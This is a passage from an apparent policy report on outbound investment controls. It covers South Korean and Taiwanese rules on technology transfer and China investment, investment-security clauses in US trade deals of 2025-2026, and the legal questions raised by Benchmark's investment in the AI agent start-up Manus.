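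### South Korea

South Korea began reviewing transfers of important technology long before the American order, under its 2006 Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology. The government keeps a list of "national core technologies", which includes the design and production of advanced memory chips. The owner of a listed technology needs approval before taking it abroad if the state helped pay for it. Otherwise the owner only has to report the transfer in advance, though the minister can still stop it on security grounds. Yeo and Bauerle Danzman note that the law also provides for review when a foreigner wants to buy a Korean company that holds such technology.

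The review applies to foreign factories because a company can't run a modern chip plant without transferring the manufacturing process to it. In January 2012 the South Korean government cleared Samsung's plan to make flash memory in Xi'an, China. In December 2017, after months of debate, it let LG Display make large OLED screens in Guangzhou, with conditions. In both cases the government mainly worried that Chinese competitors would copy Korean technology. Both projects went ahead, so the review has managed investment in China more than it has prevented it.

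It does not help control venture capital. The hypothetical fund would transfer no core technology to the Beijing designer, so it would only have to file the routine report that Korean foreign-exchange law requires for direct investments abroad.

Parliament has strengthened the 2006 law since the American order. Amendments in force since July 2025 raised the maximum fine for illegally taking core technology abroad from 1.5 billion won to 6.5 billion won (roughly $4.5 million). Parliament passed them largely in response to cases in which Korean engineers sold secrets to foreign competitors. The amendments do not extend the law to purely financial investments.

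A broad outbound ban would be costly for South Korea because its two big chipmakers make much of their memory in China. By common industry estimates, Samsung makes between a third and two fifths of its flash memory in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes a similar share of its DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi, and owns a flash memory plant in Dalian bought from Intel. These plants need regular upgrades to stay competitive. A Korean rule that treated each upgrade as a new investment in Chinese chips could slowly make the plants worthless, even if the companies were allowed to keep them. The American rule would not have this effect, since Samsung and SK Hynix are not US persons.

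Washington has restricted these plants by other means:

- **Export controls.** The plants use American chipmaking tools. In 2023 the Commerce Department gave both companies open-ended permission to ship tools to them. It announced in August 2025 that it would withdraw this permission at the end of the year, and then granted licences for 2026 only.
- **Subsidies.** Both companies accepted American money for projects in the United States in December 2024. In return they accepted the CHIPS and Science Act's limits on expansion in China for ten years.

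The United States therefore obtained some of what a Korean outbound investment law would have given it, which reduces the pressure on South Korea to pass one. A slowdown in Korean chip investment in China after 2023 would be poor evidence that the US outbound order had influenced anyone, because the companies' licences and subsidy contracts could also explain it. Neither the licences nor the contracts affect Korean investment in Chinese start-ups.

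### Bauerle Danzman's forecast

Bauerle Danzman predicted in the autumn of 2024 that Japan and South Korea were unlikely to adopt strong outbound restrictions. That forecast had held as of early December 2026, as neither country had banned its investors from funding Chinese AI or chip companies or required special notice of such deals. Japan's 2026 reform also fits Bauerle Danzman's observation that allies have followed Washington more readily on inbound investment review than on outbound.

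The reasons behind the forecast are harder to test. Dependence on foreign markets fits the Korean chipmakers well, but it is a weaker explanation for not adopting a ban limited to venture investments, which would not affect factories. The small size of the two venture markets is also an incomplete explanation, because it might have made a venture ban an easy concession for a government that wanted to please Washington. Neither government adopted one, which suggests that something else mattered too, and fear of Chinese retaliation is the most obvious candidate.

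Bauerle Danzman, discussing inbound review, mentioned another possible source of reluctance. In 2024 Biden opposed Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel on national security grounds, although Japan is a close ally and the danger was hard to see. Shigeru Ishiba, who was about to become Japan's prime minister, warned that a ban could undermine allies' trust. Biden blocked the purchase in January 2025, the day after the outbound rule took effect, and President Trump allowed a revised version that June. The episode might reasonably have made Japanese officials doubt that Washington was careful about invoking national security.

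South Korea may also have an institutional reason. The ministry that screens foreign investment also has to attract it, and Bauerle Danzman thinks this may make the country more willing to accept some risk if the economic benefits are large. The same ministry has overseen the review of core technology, so the same may be true of investment abroad.

### Taiwan

Like South Korea, Taiwan is an exporter with a small home market, but it has screened its companies' investments in China since the early 1990s. The law that governs its relations with the mainland requires investors to get permission from the Ministry of Economic Affairs. The ministry bans some kinds of investment and reviews the rest. Investors can usually report investments of $1 million or less afterwards. Most larger companies may not invest more than 60 percent of their net worth in China, although those with a recognised headquarters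 in Taiwan are exempt.

The permission requirement covers shares in private companies as well as factories, and Taiwanese investors can't avoid it just by using a company in a third country. A Taiwanese fund would therefore need approval to buy a tenth of the Beijing chip designer. Taiwan's law is broader in this respect than the American one, which covers only a few technologies.

The limits on chip plants are even stricter. For years Taiwan let its chipmakers build only older types of plant in China. In 2015 it began allowing up to three plants using 300-millimetre wafers, the large silicon discs used in modern chipmaking, if the production process was at least one generation behind the company's best in Taiwan. TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, received approval in February 2016 for a $3 billion plant in Nanjing using its 16-nanometre process. By the time the plant began production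 in 2018, TSMC was making 7-nanometre chips in Taiwan.

A limit of this kind moves with the technology, which suits Taiwan's aim of keeping its lead over China. If the leading company advances by one generation, it can take a process one generation newer to China. The American rule is meant to keep China below a particular level, so it sets a fixed line for logic chips at 16/14 nanometres. An American therefore could not invest in a Chinese company making the type of chip that Taiwan let TSMC make in Nanjing.

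Taiwan's enforcement has been weaker than its law. In July 2022, Foxconn, which assembles most iPhones, disclosed that its Chinese subsidiary had bought a stake worth close to $800 million in Tsinghua Unigroup, a troubled Chinese chip group, without asking for permission. Foxconn agreed to sell the stake that December, apparently under government pressure, and the ministry fined the company NT$10 million, or about $330,000. The fine was roughly 0.04 percent of the investment, whereas the American rule allows a civil penalty of twice the deal's value. The sale was a much heavier sanction than the fine, but the case shows that a large company could make a prohibited kind of purchase before dealing with the ministry.

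All of this happened before Biden's order. The main change since then came in April 2025, when Taiwan's legislature amended its industrial innovation law to let the government refuse or cancel large overseas investments that threaten national security or the economy. Officials said they would use it to keep the newest chip processes in Taiwan. The amendment applies to investment in any country, and much of the debate was about TSMC's plans to spend another $100 billion in Arizona. American pressure to build factories in the United States may therefore have influenced the amendment more than the American rules on China did.

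Taiwanese investment in China had been falling for years by 2023. According to official figures, China received about 84 percent of Taiwan's approved outward investment in 2010 and about 11 percent in 2023. Rising Chinese wages, American tariffs and military tension gave companies reasons to go elsewhere. Taiwan's approval system existed throughout, so it can't explain the fall by itself. Biden's order came too late to explain more than a small part of it.

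Taiwan restricted its companies' investment in China even though they needed China at least as much as Korean companies did. This weakens the argument that economies dependent on foreign markets can't restrict investment abroad. The government acted because China claims the island and because Taiwan's lead in chips is part of its security. It compromised when a complete ban would have cost its companies too much, for example by letting TSMC build a plant in Nanjing.

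Taiwan also comes closer than Britain, Japan or South Korea to meeting the Treasury's first factor for exempting an ally, which is having the power to regulate outbound investment and a record of using it. Yet the Treasury appears not to have designated Taiwan, and has not explained why. It may want stronger enforcement, or Taiwan may see little value in the exemption.

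## Investment security clauses in US trade agreements

The G7 statements did not require any government to act on outbound investment. In 2025 Washington began addressing the subject in trade deals. President Trump had ordered "reciprocal" tariffs on most trading partners that April, which gave Washington leverage in negotiations with governments that wanted a lower rate. The resulting texts differ widely on investment. Only Taiwan, which already screened outbound investment, has signed a clause that would oblige it to do so.

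### What the texts require

| Partner | Screening mentioned | Wording | If the partner doesn't comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, August 2025 | Inbound and outbound | "cooperating on" reviews | No provision |
| Japan, September 2025 | None | – | – |
| Malaysia, October 2025 | Inbound | "shall explore" a review mechanism | The US may act under its own law, or leave on 180 days' notice |
| Cambodia, October 2025 | None, but information on inbound investment | "shall cooperate" in providing it on request | The same, with six months' notice |
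| South Korea, November 2025 | Inbound and outbound | Leaders "acknowledged the need" for alignment | No provision |
| Taiwan, February 2026 | Inbound and outbound | "shall maintain and apply" a review mechanism | The same as Malaysia, with six months' notice |
| Indonesia, February 2026 | Inbound | "shall establish and apply" a review mechanism | The same, with 30 days' notice |

The American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office made that agreement, standing in for embassies because the United States does not formally recognise Taiwan. The text calls for a "comprehensive" mechanism but does not list the technologies, countries or types of deal the mechanism must cover. The Global Taiwan Institute's *What's in the New US-Taiwan Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) describes closer coordination with Washington as the new element.

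The investment security clauses in the Southeast Asian agreements deal with inbound investment. Indonesia must set up inbound screening, according to the text reproduced in the World Trade Institute's *Indonesia* (2026). Malaysia only has to explore doing so, according to the text in the American Presidency Project's *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025). Cambodia doesn't have to screen investments, but the agreement in the World Trade Institute's *Cambodia* requires it to share what it knows about other countries' investments on its territory if the United States asks. American officials were presumably concerned about Chinese companies building factories in the region. Indonesia and Malaysia also promise to cooperate on "matters related to investment security", which is broad enough for American officials to raise outbound investment but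 doesn't oblige either government to restrict it.

The EU and South Korean texts mention outbound investment, but neither is a binding agreement. The White House's *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025) describes itself as a first step, and Barnes & Thornburg's *U.S., EU Announce Framework for Trade Agreement* calls the framework non-binding. The EU was already reviewing outbound investment when it made its promise on the subject. The German Marshall Fund's *Trade Explainer* says the US and EU will keep distinct economic security doctrines.

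The EU statement contains a more definite bargain on chips. The EU plans to adopt technology security requirements in line with American ones, and once those are in place, the United States will try to make it easier to export AI chips to Europe. The statement includes no comparable US commitment in return for investment screening.

The White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump’s Meeting* (2025) with President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea lists "enhancing inbound investment and outbound investment regulations" as part of the two countries' alignment. "Enhancing" suggests changing the rules, which is a little stronger than the EU's wording. But the law firm Thompson Hine noted in *White House Announces Details on U.S.-South Korea Trade Deal* (2025) that no formal agreement had yet been released. According to the Office of the US Trade Representative's *Fact Sheet*, a joint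 committee was still to write down the commitments.

The *Joint Statement on the Framework Agreement between the United States and Japan* (Cabinet Secretariat of Japan, 2025) covers tariffs and purchases, including 100 Boeing aircraft, but does not mention investment screening.

### Breaches, rewards and a missing clause

The four signed agreements handle breaches similarly. A party that thinks the other has not complied must seek consultations "when practicable", and may then act under its own law. No neutral panel rules on the dispute, so Washington can decide for itself whether its partner has complied. Each agreement takes effect only after both sides have completed their legal procedures.

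Some agreements attach a specific penalty to other breaches, but none attaches one to a breach of the investment clause. If Malaysia or Indonesia makes a new trade deal with a country that jeopardises "essential U.S. interests", and consultations fail, the United States may end the agreement and restore the tariff rate from Trump's April 2025 order. Taiwan risks something similar if it makes such a deal with a "covered nation", a category in US law that includes China.

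The agreements offer partners a vague reward for cooperating on security. If Washington decides that a partner is cooperating, it may take that into account when it administers export controls and, for every partner except Cambodia, investment reviews. The commitment to Taiwan is firmer, in that the United States will consider how well Taiwan has carried out the security section when deciding on tariff exceptions.

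Washington obtained much tougher terms on imports and exports than on investment. When it restricts imports from a third country on security grounds and notifies the partner, Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan must adopt measures of equivalent effect, with some qualifications, and Cambodia must adopt similar ones. All four must also prevent "backfill" of American export controls, which here means selling China the goods that American companies may not sell. No clause requires a partner to match an American investment ban or to stop its own funds from replacing American capital. The import terms show that the negotiators could write a matching clause, so Washington either didn't ask for one on investment or dropped the request.

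One provision could still affect outbound investment indirectly. All four partners promise to cooperate "with a view to restricting transactions" between their nationals and organisations on the US Entity List. The texts don't define transactions, so American officials could argue that the word includes buying shares. A Malaysian fund might eventually have to avoid investing in a Chinese chip company on the list. This would go further than the Entity List, which does not restrict investment. But the partners promise only to work towards a restriction, and they set no deadline.

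### How a tariff threat differs from persuasion

Persuading an ally to adopt outbound investment rules means convincing its government that its own investors are a danger. Britain and the EU asked for evidence and then continued to study the question. This is slow, but a government that has been convinced will probably enforce its law properly and keep it after Washington loses interest. The US Treasury's exemption for designated countries is a small reward for allies that already have such a law.

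A tariff threat can lead a government to accept investment rules it doesn't believe in, because the tariff would hurt its exporters. In November 2026 American officials proposed a tariff of up to 35 percent on Vietnam, or 20 percent if it concludes a trade agreement, as Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies, Led by Vietnam* (2026) reports. If trade stays the same, the difference is $150 million a year in duty on each $1 billion of exports. American importers would pay the duty, but Vietnamese exporters would probably lose orders or have to cut their prices. The Treasury's exemption would probably save far less, a few million dollars a year, mostly for Americans.

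The comparison overstates the incentive to comply with the investment clause, though, because the $150 million is a reason to accept the whole agreement, not that clause in particular. Suppose losing its deal would cost a partner $1 billion a year and outbound screening would cost it $30 million. Screening is then worthwhile only if the partner sees at least a 3 percent chance that Washington would abandon the deal over that clause alone. But abandoning the deal would put at risk everything else Washington had won. South Korea's deal includes $350 billion of Korean investment in the United States, and Japan promised up to $550 billion in investments and loans. An American president might reasonably overlook a missing screening law to keep that money coming.

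The partner could also pass a weak law. A government that screens investments only to keep US tariffs on its goods down has little reason to block any, and the clauses set no minimum standard by which Washington could judge the law.

Tariff pressure also makes it harder to tell whether the American investment rules influence allies. If Indonesia screens investment because it fears a tariff, this is not a signalling effect, because the threat would have worked even without US restrictions on American investors. A law passed after one of these agreements would therefore be weaker evidence that Biden's order influenced allies than the same law passed without an agreement.

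### What the Supreme Court changed

On 20 February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let a president impose tariffs. The Act was the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs. Biden had also used it for the outbound investment order, but the ruling concerned tariffs, and Congress had already given the investment programme its own statute.

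In *"Trade Deals" Under Reciprocal Tariff Framework Have Uncertain (and Maybe Varying) Futures* (2026), the lawyer Ashley Bodden wrote that the ruling had left the legal basis of many trade deals uncertain. The ruling also removed the legal basis for the tariff rates that the Malaysian and Indonesian agreements name as a penalty.

Analysts disagreed about how much leverage the US had left after the Supreme Court's tariff ruling. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How the Supreme Court Tariff Decision Could Affect Trump's China Negotiations* argued that speed is a form of leverage, and that the remaining tariff laws are slower because they require investigations or have limits. One of them, Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, allows a tariff of at most 15 percent, which expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House’s plan B on tariffs* expected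 that some countries might reassess their position. By contrast, *Doubling Down* (2026), from RSIS in Singapore, called the ruling a "procedural speed bump" and warned that tariffs under other laws might leave countries worse off than before.

Events since then have mostly supported the view from Singapore. In July the administration imposed tariffs of 10 or 12.5 percent on 60 economies, saying they had done too little about goods made with forced labour. It used Section 301 of the same Trade Act, which allows action against unfair foreign practices after an investigation. Small businesses sued within days, arguing that Trump was trying to revive duties the Supreme Court had already ruled illegal (South China Morning Post's *US small businesses sue Trump administration over new ‘forced labour’ tariffs* (2026)). They were still arguing their case at the Court of International Trade in October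 (Law360's *Forced Labor Tariff Lacks Justification, Biz Group Tells Court*).

Then, on 25 November, USTR (2026) found that 14 economies, including all seven partners in the table, had unreasonable policies on manufacturing capacity, and proposed tariffs on those economies. The proposed 15 percent for the EU, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan matches the ceilings in their existing deals, as China Money Network's *U.S. Proposes New Tariffs on China and 13 Other Trade Partners* (2026) explains. Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia would face 18 percent, one percentage point below the rate Indonesia accepted in February, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

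None of these new tariffs was in effect in early December, and people who wanted to speak at the hearings had until 5 January to apply. Courts may intervene again. Federal courts had already cut down the tariff programme twice in 2026, according to *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners* (Almazora, 2026).

Partners do not seem to have treated the ruling as a way out of their agreements. Even after the July tariffs, Japan's trade minister, Akazawa, said that "last year's agreement remains unchanged" (Adnkronos, *Japan Trade Minister, USTR Reaffirm Tariff Cap Arrangement*).

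So the ruling made tariff pressure slower and less certain but did not end it. It probably weakened US leverage over investment screening more than over trade. CFR's *After the Supreme Court Ruling, What Is Next for Trump's Tariffs* expected the decision to curtail tariff threats over matters outside trade, such as Greenland. Section 301 requires a finding about a particular foreign practice, and the findings so far concern forced labour and factory capacity. A president who wanted to punish South Korea for failing to screen its venture funds would need a different finding or a less direct method.

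Washington has more leverage over countries that have not yet signed an agreement. Vietnam, India and Singapore would each get a lower tariff rate by signing, and American negotiators can require an investment clause in return. Singapore's rate would fall from 20 to 10 percent. A Singaporean promise to screen outbound investment would matter more than a Cambodian one, because many funds that invest in Chinese technology have offices in Singapore.

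### Have the clauses changed any partner's rules?

There is no clear case of a partner changing a law or rule because of one of these clauses. Taiwan has come closest to promising a change. According to TIPLO's *U.S., Taiwan sign reciprocal trade pact, bolstering bilateral strategic economic ties*, Taiwan will continue to refine its export control and investment review regulations. It was already doing so before the agreement, and had last strengthened its powers ten months earlier.

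The EU and Japan both tightened their inbound investment rules in 2026. The law firm Clifford Chance describes the two reforms in *Trade tensions and supply chain resilience are reshaping FDI screening* (2026) without connecting either to a trade deal. The EU had been working on its regulation well before the joint statement, and Japan's statement with Washington had no screening clause to implement. Clifford Chance expected European progress on outbound investment to remain gradual.

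Indonesia would be the best test of whether these clauses work, because its clause requires it to create a screening mechanism and is unrelated to any policy it had already announced to the G7 or the EU. If Indonesia issued a decree copying CFIUS soon after the agreement took effect, that would be good evidence that the clause worked, although only for inbound screening. Smaller administrative changes there or in Malaysia could easily go unnoticed abroad.

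### Why Rhodium expects more pressure

Rhodium Group forecast in October 2026 that Washington will use these clauses to press partners on investment screening and export controls, and its main reason is competition. The Treasury's proposed rule would ban many American investments in Chinese biotechnology. Rhodium reports that the Treasury worries about large American drug companies losing access to Chinese innovation while European and other rivals can still buy it. Rhodium also mentions indirect dependencies. For example, American patients might come to rely on a drug that a European company developed with a Chinese partner that an American company was not allowed to fund.

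The forecast is plausible, because companies that lose deals to foreign rivals will complain to Washington, and the COINS Act already directs the executive branch to seek similar rules abroad. But the clauses are poorly suited to this problem. Europe has some of the strongest competitors in pharmaceuticals, and the EU has promised only to cooperate on reviews. Its 2025 request to member states also left out most of biotechnology. Taiwan's clause is binding, but its drug industry is much smaller. American officials would have to negotiate new terms with Europe, or threaten tariffs to make it interpret the existing terms more broadly than the text requires.

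### Partners' objections

Indonesia resisted some of the security terms. According to *Indonesia, US Reach Agreement on Reciprocal Trade*, published by Indonesia's Cabinet Secretariat, the United States agreed to drop articles on nuclear reactors, the South China Sea, and border defence and security, leaving an agreement "purely related to trade". The signed text partly supports this account. It lacks the promise, found in the Malaysian and Taiwanese agreements, not to buy nuclear reactors from certain countries. But it still requires Indonesia to screen inbound investment and align with American export controls, so it is not purely a trade agreement.

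The agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia contain other reservations. Any screening mechanism Malaysia adopts is to follow "widely accepted international best practices", which need not be American ones. Cambodia will share information about investors only under an agreed confidentiality protocol, and several of its other security duties apply only where consistent with its sovereign interests. In Taiwan, the legislature could object, since it must approve the deal and has an opposition majority, as The Standard's *US, Taiwan finalize deal to cut tariffs, boost purchases of US goods* reported in February.

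Partners can also fairly ask what they get in return. The agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia and Taiwan allow the United States to impose additional tariffs for economic or national security reasons, so a government that screens every investment as asked could still face a higher rate. In its November proposals, the United States would keep several partners at their negotiated rates but also accuses them of unreasonable trade practices. Gundermann (2026) argues in *USTR’s Overcapacity Findings* that the proposed tariffs will hurt American efforts to deal with global excess capacity. The tariffs may also hurt its efforts on investment screening, because Washington is asking many of the same governments to give up business in China.

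## Benchmark's investment in Manus

While Washington was pressing other governments to screen investment, it also had to decide how its own rule applied to an American deal. In spring 2025 the Silicon Valley venture firm Benchmark, an early backer of eBay, Uber and Snap, led a $75 million investment in the Chinese-founded start-up behind Manus. Manus is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as screening résumés or planning trips with little human help. The Treasury questioned the investment within weeks, and a year later China blocked the start-up's sale to Facebook's owner, Meta.

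### From Beijing to Singapore to Meta

The start-up, Butterfly Effect, began as a Beijing company in April 2022 and added a Singapore company around 2023, according to Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese lawyer's reconstruction of the case. Engineers at the Beijing company developed the early version of Manus, and the founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28 percent of that company in early 2025. Manus came out in March 2025.

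SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025) cites a Bloomberg report of 25 April that Benchmark's round valued Butterfly Effect at about $500 million. That was five times its value after an earlier round, in which the Chinese technology group Tencent and HSG, the former Chinese arm of Sequoia, invested about $10 million. A Benchmark partner joined the board.

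On 9 May, Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025) reported that the Treasury had asked Benchmark whether the outbound rule covered the investment and, if not, why not. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury of the deal. Semafor relied on unnamed sources, and Benchmark and the Treasury declined to comment.

After the Benchmark round, the start-up's leaders discussed setting up a new headquarters outside China, according to The Information's *Startup Behind Manus AI Agent Navigates U.S.-China Tensions After Benchmark Deal*. They also considered splitting their Chinese and foreign businesses into separate companies. The team moved to Singapore in July 2025, according to Caixin (2026). China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026) reports that Manus closed its Chinese offices and laid off staff.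 By December, the company said, it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco and annual recurring revenue of more than $100 million.

Manus announced on 29 December that it was joining Meta. Neither company disclosed the price, which press reports put at between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Smith (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup*, quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying that Manus would have no continuing Chinese ownership and would stop operating in China. The deal closed the same month, according to the law firm O’Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta’s Acquisition of Manus* (2026).

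China's commerce ministry said on 8 January 2026 that it would assess the purchase. On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, announced that it had prohibited the purchase and ordered the parties to revoke the deal, as Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reported.

### Was Manus Chinese under the American rule?

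Benchmark is a US person and bought shares in a private company, so the rule covered the deal if Manus both had the necessary ties to China and did work of a kind the rule lists. Several large American law firms had advised Benchmark that it did not need to notify the Treasury, on the grounds that Manus met neither condition.

On the first condition, the lawyers pointed out that the parent was a Cayman Islands company with employees in the United States, Singapore, Japan and China. According to one of Semafor's sources, Manus also kept its data outside China, on servers run by Western companies. But U.S. Treasury's *Person of a country of concern* covers a company incorporated abroad if its headquarters or principal place of business is in China, and U.S. Treasury's *Principal place of business* (2024) defines the latter as the main location from which managers direct the company. The location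 of the servers is therefore irrelevant, and the spread of staff matters less than where Xiao and the other managers worked. SiliconANGLE called the company Beijing-based in April 2025. The discussions after Benchmark's investment about a new headquarters outside China also suggest that the old one was in China.

Ownership is a separate test. If the $500 million valuation included the $75 million raised, that money bought 15 percent of the company and left 85 percent with the founders, staff and earlier investors. Chinese citizens count as Chinese owners wherever they live, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents. Together, Chinese owners may well have held more than half of the company, but the full list of shareholders is not public.

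The lawyers' argument on the first condition therefore looks weak. Manus's later move to Singapore does not change this, because the rule applies to the facts at the time of the purchase. Rhodium Group writes that the Treasury struggled to justify its review after Manus moved, but the inquiry began about two months before the move.

### Does building on other firms' models count?

Benchmark had a better argument on the second condition. Its lawyers called Manus a "wrapper", a product built on other companies' models. According to Semafor, Manus used models from Anthropic and Alibaba, among others, and only fine-tuned some of them. Fine-tuning is extra training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

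The definition of an AI system in U.S. Treasury (2024) includes any software that runs on a model, so the Manus agent was an AI system. But under a note to the rule, a company that builds such software counts as developing AI only if it designs or substantively modifies the underlying model. *Reverse CFIUS 制度对套壳 AI 产品的适用性分析* (Xie and Ren, 2025), published by the Chinese law firm Han Kun, explains how this applies to wrappers. On this reading, Manus could write any amount of software around Anthropic's model without developing a covered system.

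Officials could most easily disagree with the lawyers about fine-tuning. The Treasury considers a modification substantive if it advances or repurposes what a model can do. Xie and Ren also cite a senior Treasury official's reported view that fine-tuning counts as development, while using a commercial model off the shelf does not. An article in the National Law Review mentions an exception for some fine-tuning of other firms' models, but it covers only a company's internal, non-commercial use, and Manus sold subscriptions.

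Manus would still have to cross one of the rule's thresholds. Nothing public suggests that it built its agent for military, surveillance or hacking purposes, so whether it crosses one probably depends on computing power. The Treasury adds up the computation behind all the models that a company combines into one system. Xie and Ren point out that the Treasury has not explained when a company that makes a wrapper must count the computation behind the underlying model.

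This could decide the case. Suppose a start-up takes a model with 30 billion parameters that another company trained on 10 trillion tokens, and fine-tunes it on 1 billion more. By the same rule of thumb as before, these invented numbers give two very different totals:

- The fine-tuning alone takes 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, less than a five-hundredth of the 10²³ that would require a notification.
- With the original training included, the total is 1.8 × 10²⁴, which is eighteen times the notification threshold but still below the level for a ban.

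The second method seems closer to the rule's wording, since the threshold refers to the computing power used to train the whole system. But it would cover almost any start-up that fine-tunes a good open model, and it would make the investment illegal if training the original model took more than 10²⁵ operations.

Semafor also raised a broader objection to the wrapper argument. Manus's chief scientist, Ji Yichao, had written that the agent showed "emergent capabilities", and much recent progress in AI has come from how developers run models rather than how they train them. A wrapper company might therefore advance Chinese AI without modifying any model. This possibility is a good reason to change the rule, as the Treasury has since proposed, but it doesn't make Benchmark's deal a breach of the 2025 version.

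The legal advice would help Benchmark show that it had looked into the matter. It would be less useful as a defence if the lawyers were wrong, because the rule depends on what an investor knew about the facts. Benchmark presumably knew where the managers worked and which models they had fine-tuned.

### An inquiry without a published result

The Treasury does not appear to have announced any finding about Benchmark or penalised it. The programme's first penalty, the $200,000 fine on Amidi, came 17 months after Semafor's report. Officials may have accepted the wrapper argument, or lost interest once Manus left China, or they may still be investigating. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee, senators complained that the Treasury had released no details of a programme-wide review due in April 2025. Other investors therefore learned very little about how officials treat wrappers.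 They could not easily ask, because the Treasury still had no procedure for giving advisory opinions as of May 2026, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026).

The maximum fine was also smaller than the profit. Meta paid at least four times Manus's valuation of eight months earlier, so each dollar Benchmark invested became about four, before any dilution or costs. The maximum civil penalty is twice the investment, so Benchmark would still have made a profit of about a dollar for each dollar invested. However, few start-ups do this well, and prison sentences for wilful violations are a stronger deterrent than fines.

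The criticism may have worried other firms more. Josh Wolfe of the venture firm Lux Capital wrote that the investment "makes zero sense", and Delian Asparouhov of Founders Fund described Benchmark's partners as assets to China. Senator Cornyn, who had sponsored outbound investment bills, also attacked the deal. Semafor reports that the Treasury sent its inquiry after people in the technology industry criticised Benchmark. If the criticism prompted the inquiry, famous firms have more to fear from a borderline deal than obscure ones do, because their rivals are watching them.

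### Why start-ups move, and what moving achieves

According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the American rule can lead a Chinese start-up to move abroad even when the rule doesn't apply to it. Venture managers whose limited partners worry about exposure to China make relocation a condition of investing. A contract may require key staff to leave China, or the company to stop serving Chinese customers or to buy back the investor's shares if regulators intervene. The law firm says that several prominent AI companies have followed this pattern.

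Moving to Singapore changes the result of the headquarters and management tests, but not the ownership test. A founder who moves there remains a Chinese citizen, so a company with mostly Chinese shareholders can still be a covered foreign person. To avoid that, it would also need enough non-Chinese shareholders to bring the Chinese share below half.

The US rule is meant to stop American money and advice from strengthening Chinese AI. Manus took its core team out of China, left the Chinese market and joined an American company, so by that measure its relocation was closer to a success for the policy than an evasion of it, although the engineers it laid off may have taken their knowledge to Chinese competitors. China Money Network describes the move as a way to bypass the restrictions, which may be true, but the rule wasn't the only reason for it. The Information took the discussions about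 a new headquarters as a sign that the start-up did not want its Chinese roots to limit its US business.

### China blocks the exit

China stopped the sale under the foreign investment review rules it has had in force since 2021. Kenneth Zhou (2026), in *The Meta-Manus deal*, thinks this was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign acquisition in China's AI sector under those rules. Chinese law defines foreign investment to include indirect investment in China, and the NDRC referred to the "Manus project" rather than to the Singapore company. Chambers infers that officials focused on the research that had begun in Beijing rather than on the company's address. Officials gave no reasons for the decision, and the law allows no appeal. Morgan Lewis says export controls would have been a poor alternative because China's list of controlled technologies does not specifically cover AI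 agents, and those controls do not let officials reverse a completed deal.

A government can enforce such an order abroad only if the parties still have something to lose at home. During the review, China reportedly barred Manus's co-founders from leaving the country (The Independent, *Meta’s $2bn deal to buy AI startup Manus is blocked by China*, 2026).

Meta complied. By August, Tencent, HSG, the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund and others had bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to a source quoted in Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026). Benchmark, the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta, did not take part, and Tencent took over its former stake.

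AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026) reports that Butterfly Effect raised more than $500 million in October in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital (the title gives the sum in Singapore dollars). The company had reportedly sought a valuation of $4 billion, double what Meta had paid, according to China Money Network's *Manus Secures Over $500 Million Funding Post China’s Rejection of Meta’s Acquisition* (2026). It was also considering a joint venture incorporated in China, which could lead to a Hong Kong listing in 2027 or later. Chinese investors thus fully replaced the American capital, although the gap resulted from Beijing's order rather than the American rule.

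Benchmark seems to have kept its profit. According to The Information's *The Asterisk on Benchmark’s Manus Exit*, it had already paid out the proceeds to its own investors when China blocked the sale. The article also quotes a lawyer who thinks Meta would find it difficult to recover money from Manus's investors. The next venture firm may be less lucky, because a careful buyer will now want Chinese clearance before it pays, and the review can take about seven months.

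The risk of a blocked sale can be enough to stop an investment. In the earlier invented example, a fund expected $30 million from a Chinese start-up and $25 million from the alternative. If a blocked sale would leave the fund with only $10 million, the Chinese deal becomes worse than the alternative once the chance of a block passes 25 percent. A stock market listing may not help much. The law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026) describes how Chinese regulators are also tightening the rules for offshore companies that list Chinese businesses.

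It is unclear how far Beijing will take this. Yuyuan Tantian, a Chinese commentary account, argued that the decision was not a ban on AI companies going abroad. But Morgan Lewis warns that even a minority investor with material influence over a company could face a review.

The firm also expects the two governments to reinforce each other, because China's claim over a relocated start-up gives American officials a reason to treat it as Chinese. That is a plausible prediction of officials' attitudes, but Beijing's claim to jurisdiction does not by itself make a company Chinese under the 2025 rule, which tests the company's location and ownership.

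### Did the case have a chilling effect?

Benchmark invested in Manus almost four months after the American rule took effect, so the rule did not deter every leading firm from investing in Chinese-founded AI companies. It may still have deterred many others, though Benchmark's critics might have refused to invest in Manus even without the rule.

If American firms avoided wrapper start-ups altogether after May 2025, that would be a chilling effect, because many of these deals would only need a report to the Treasury even on a strict reading of the rule. One case cannot show whether firms avoided them. The clearest evidence of a response in this case is Manus's own move, which the rule did not require, rather than anything its investors did.

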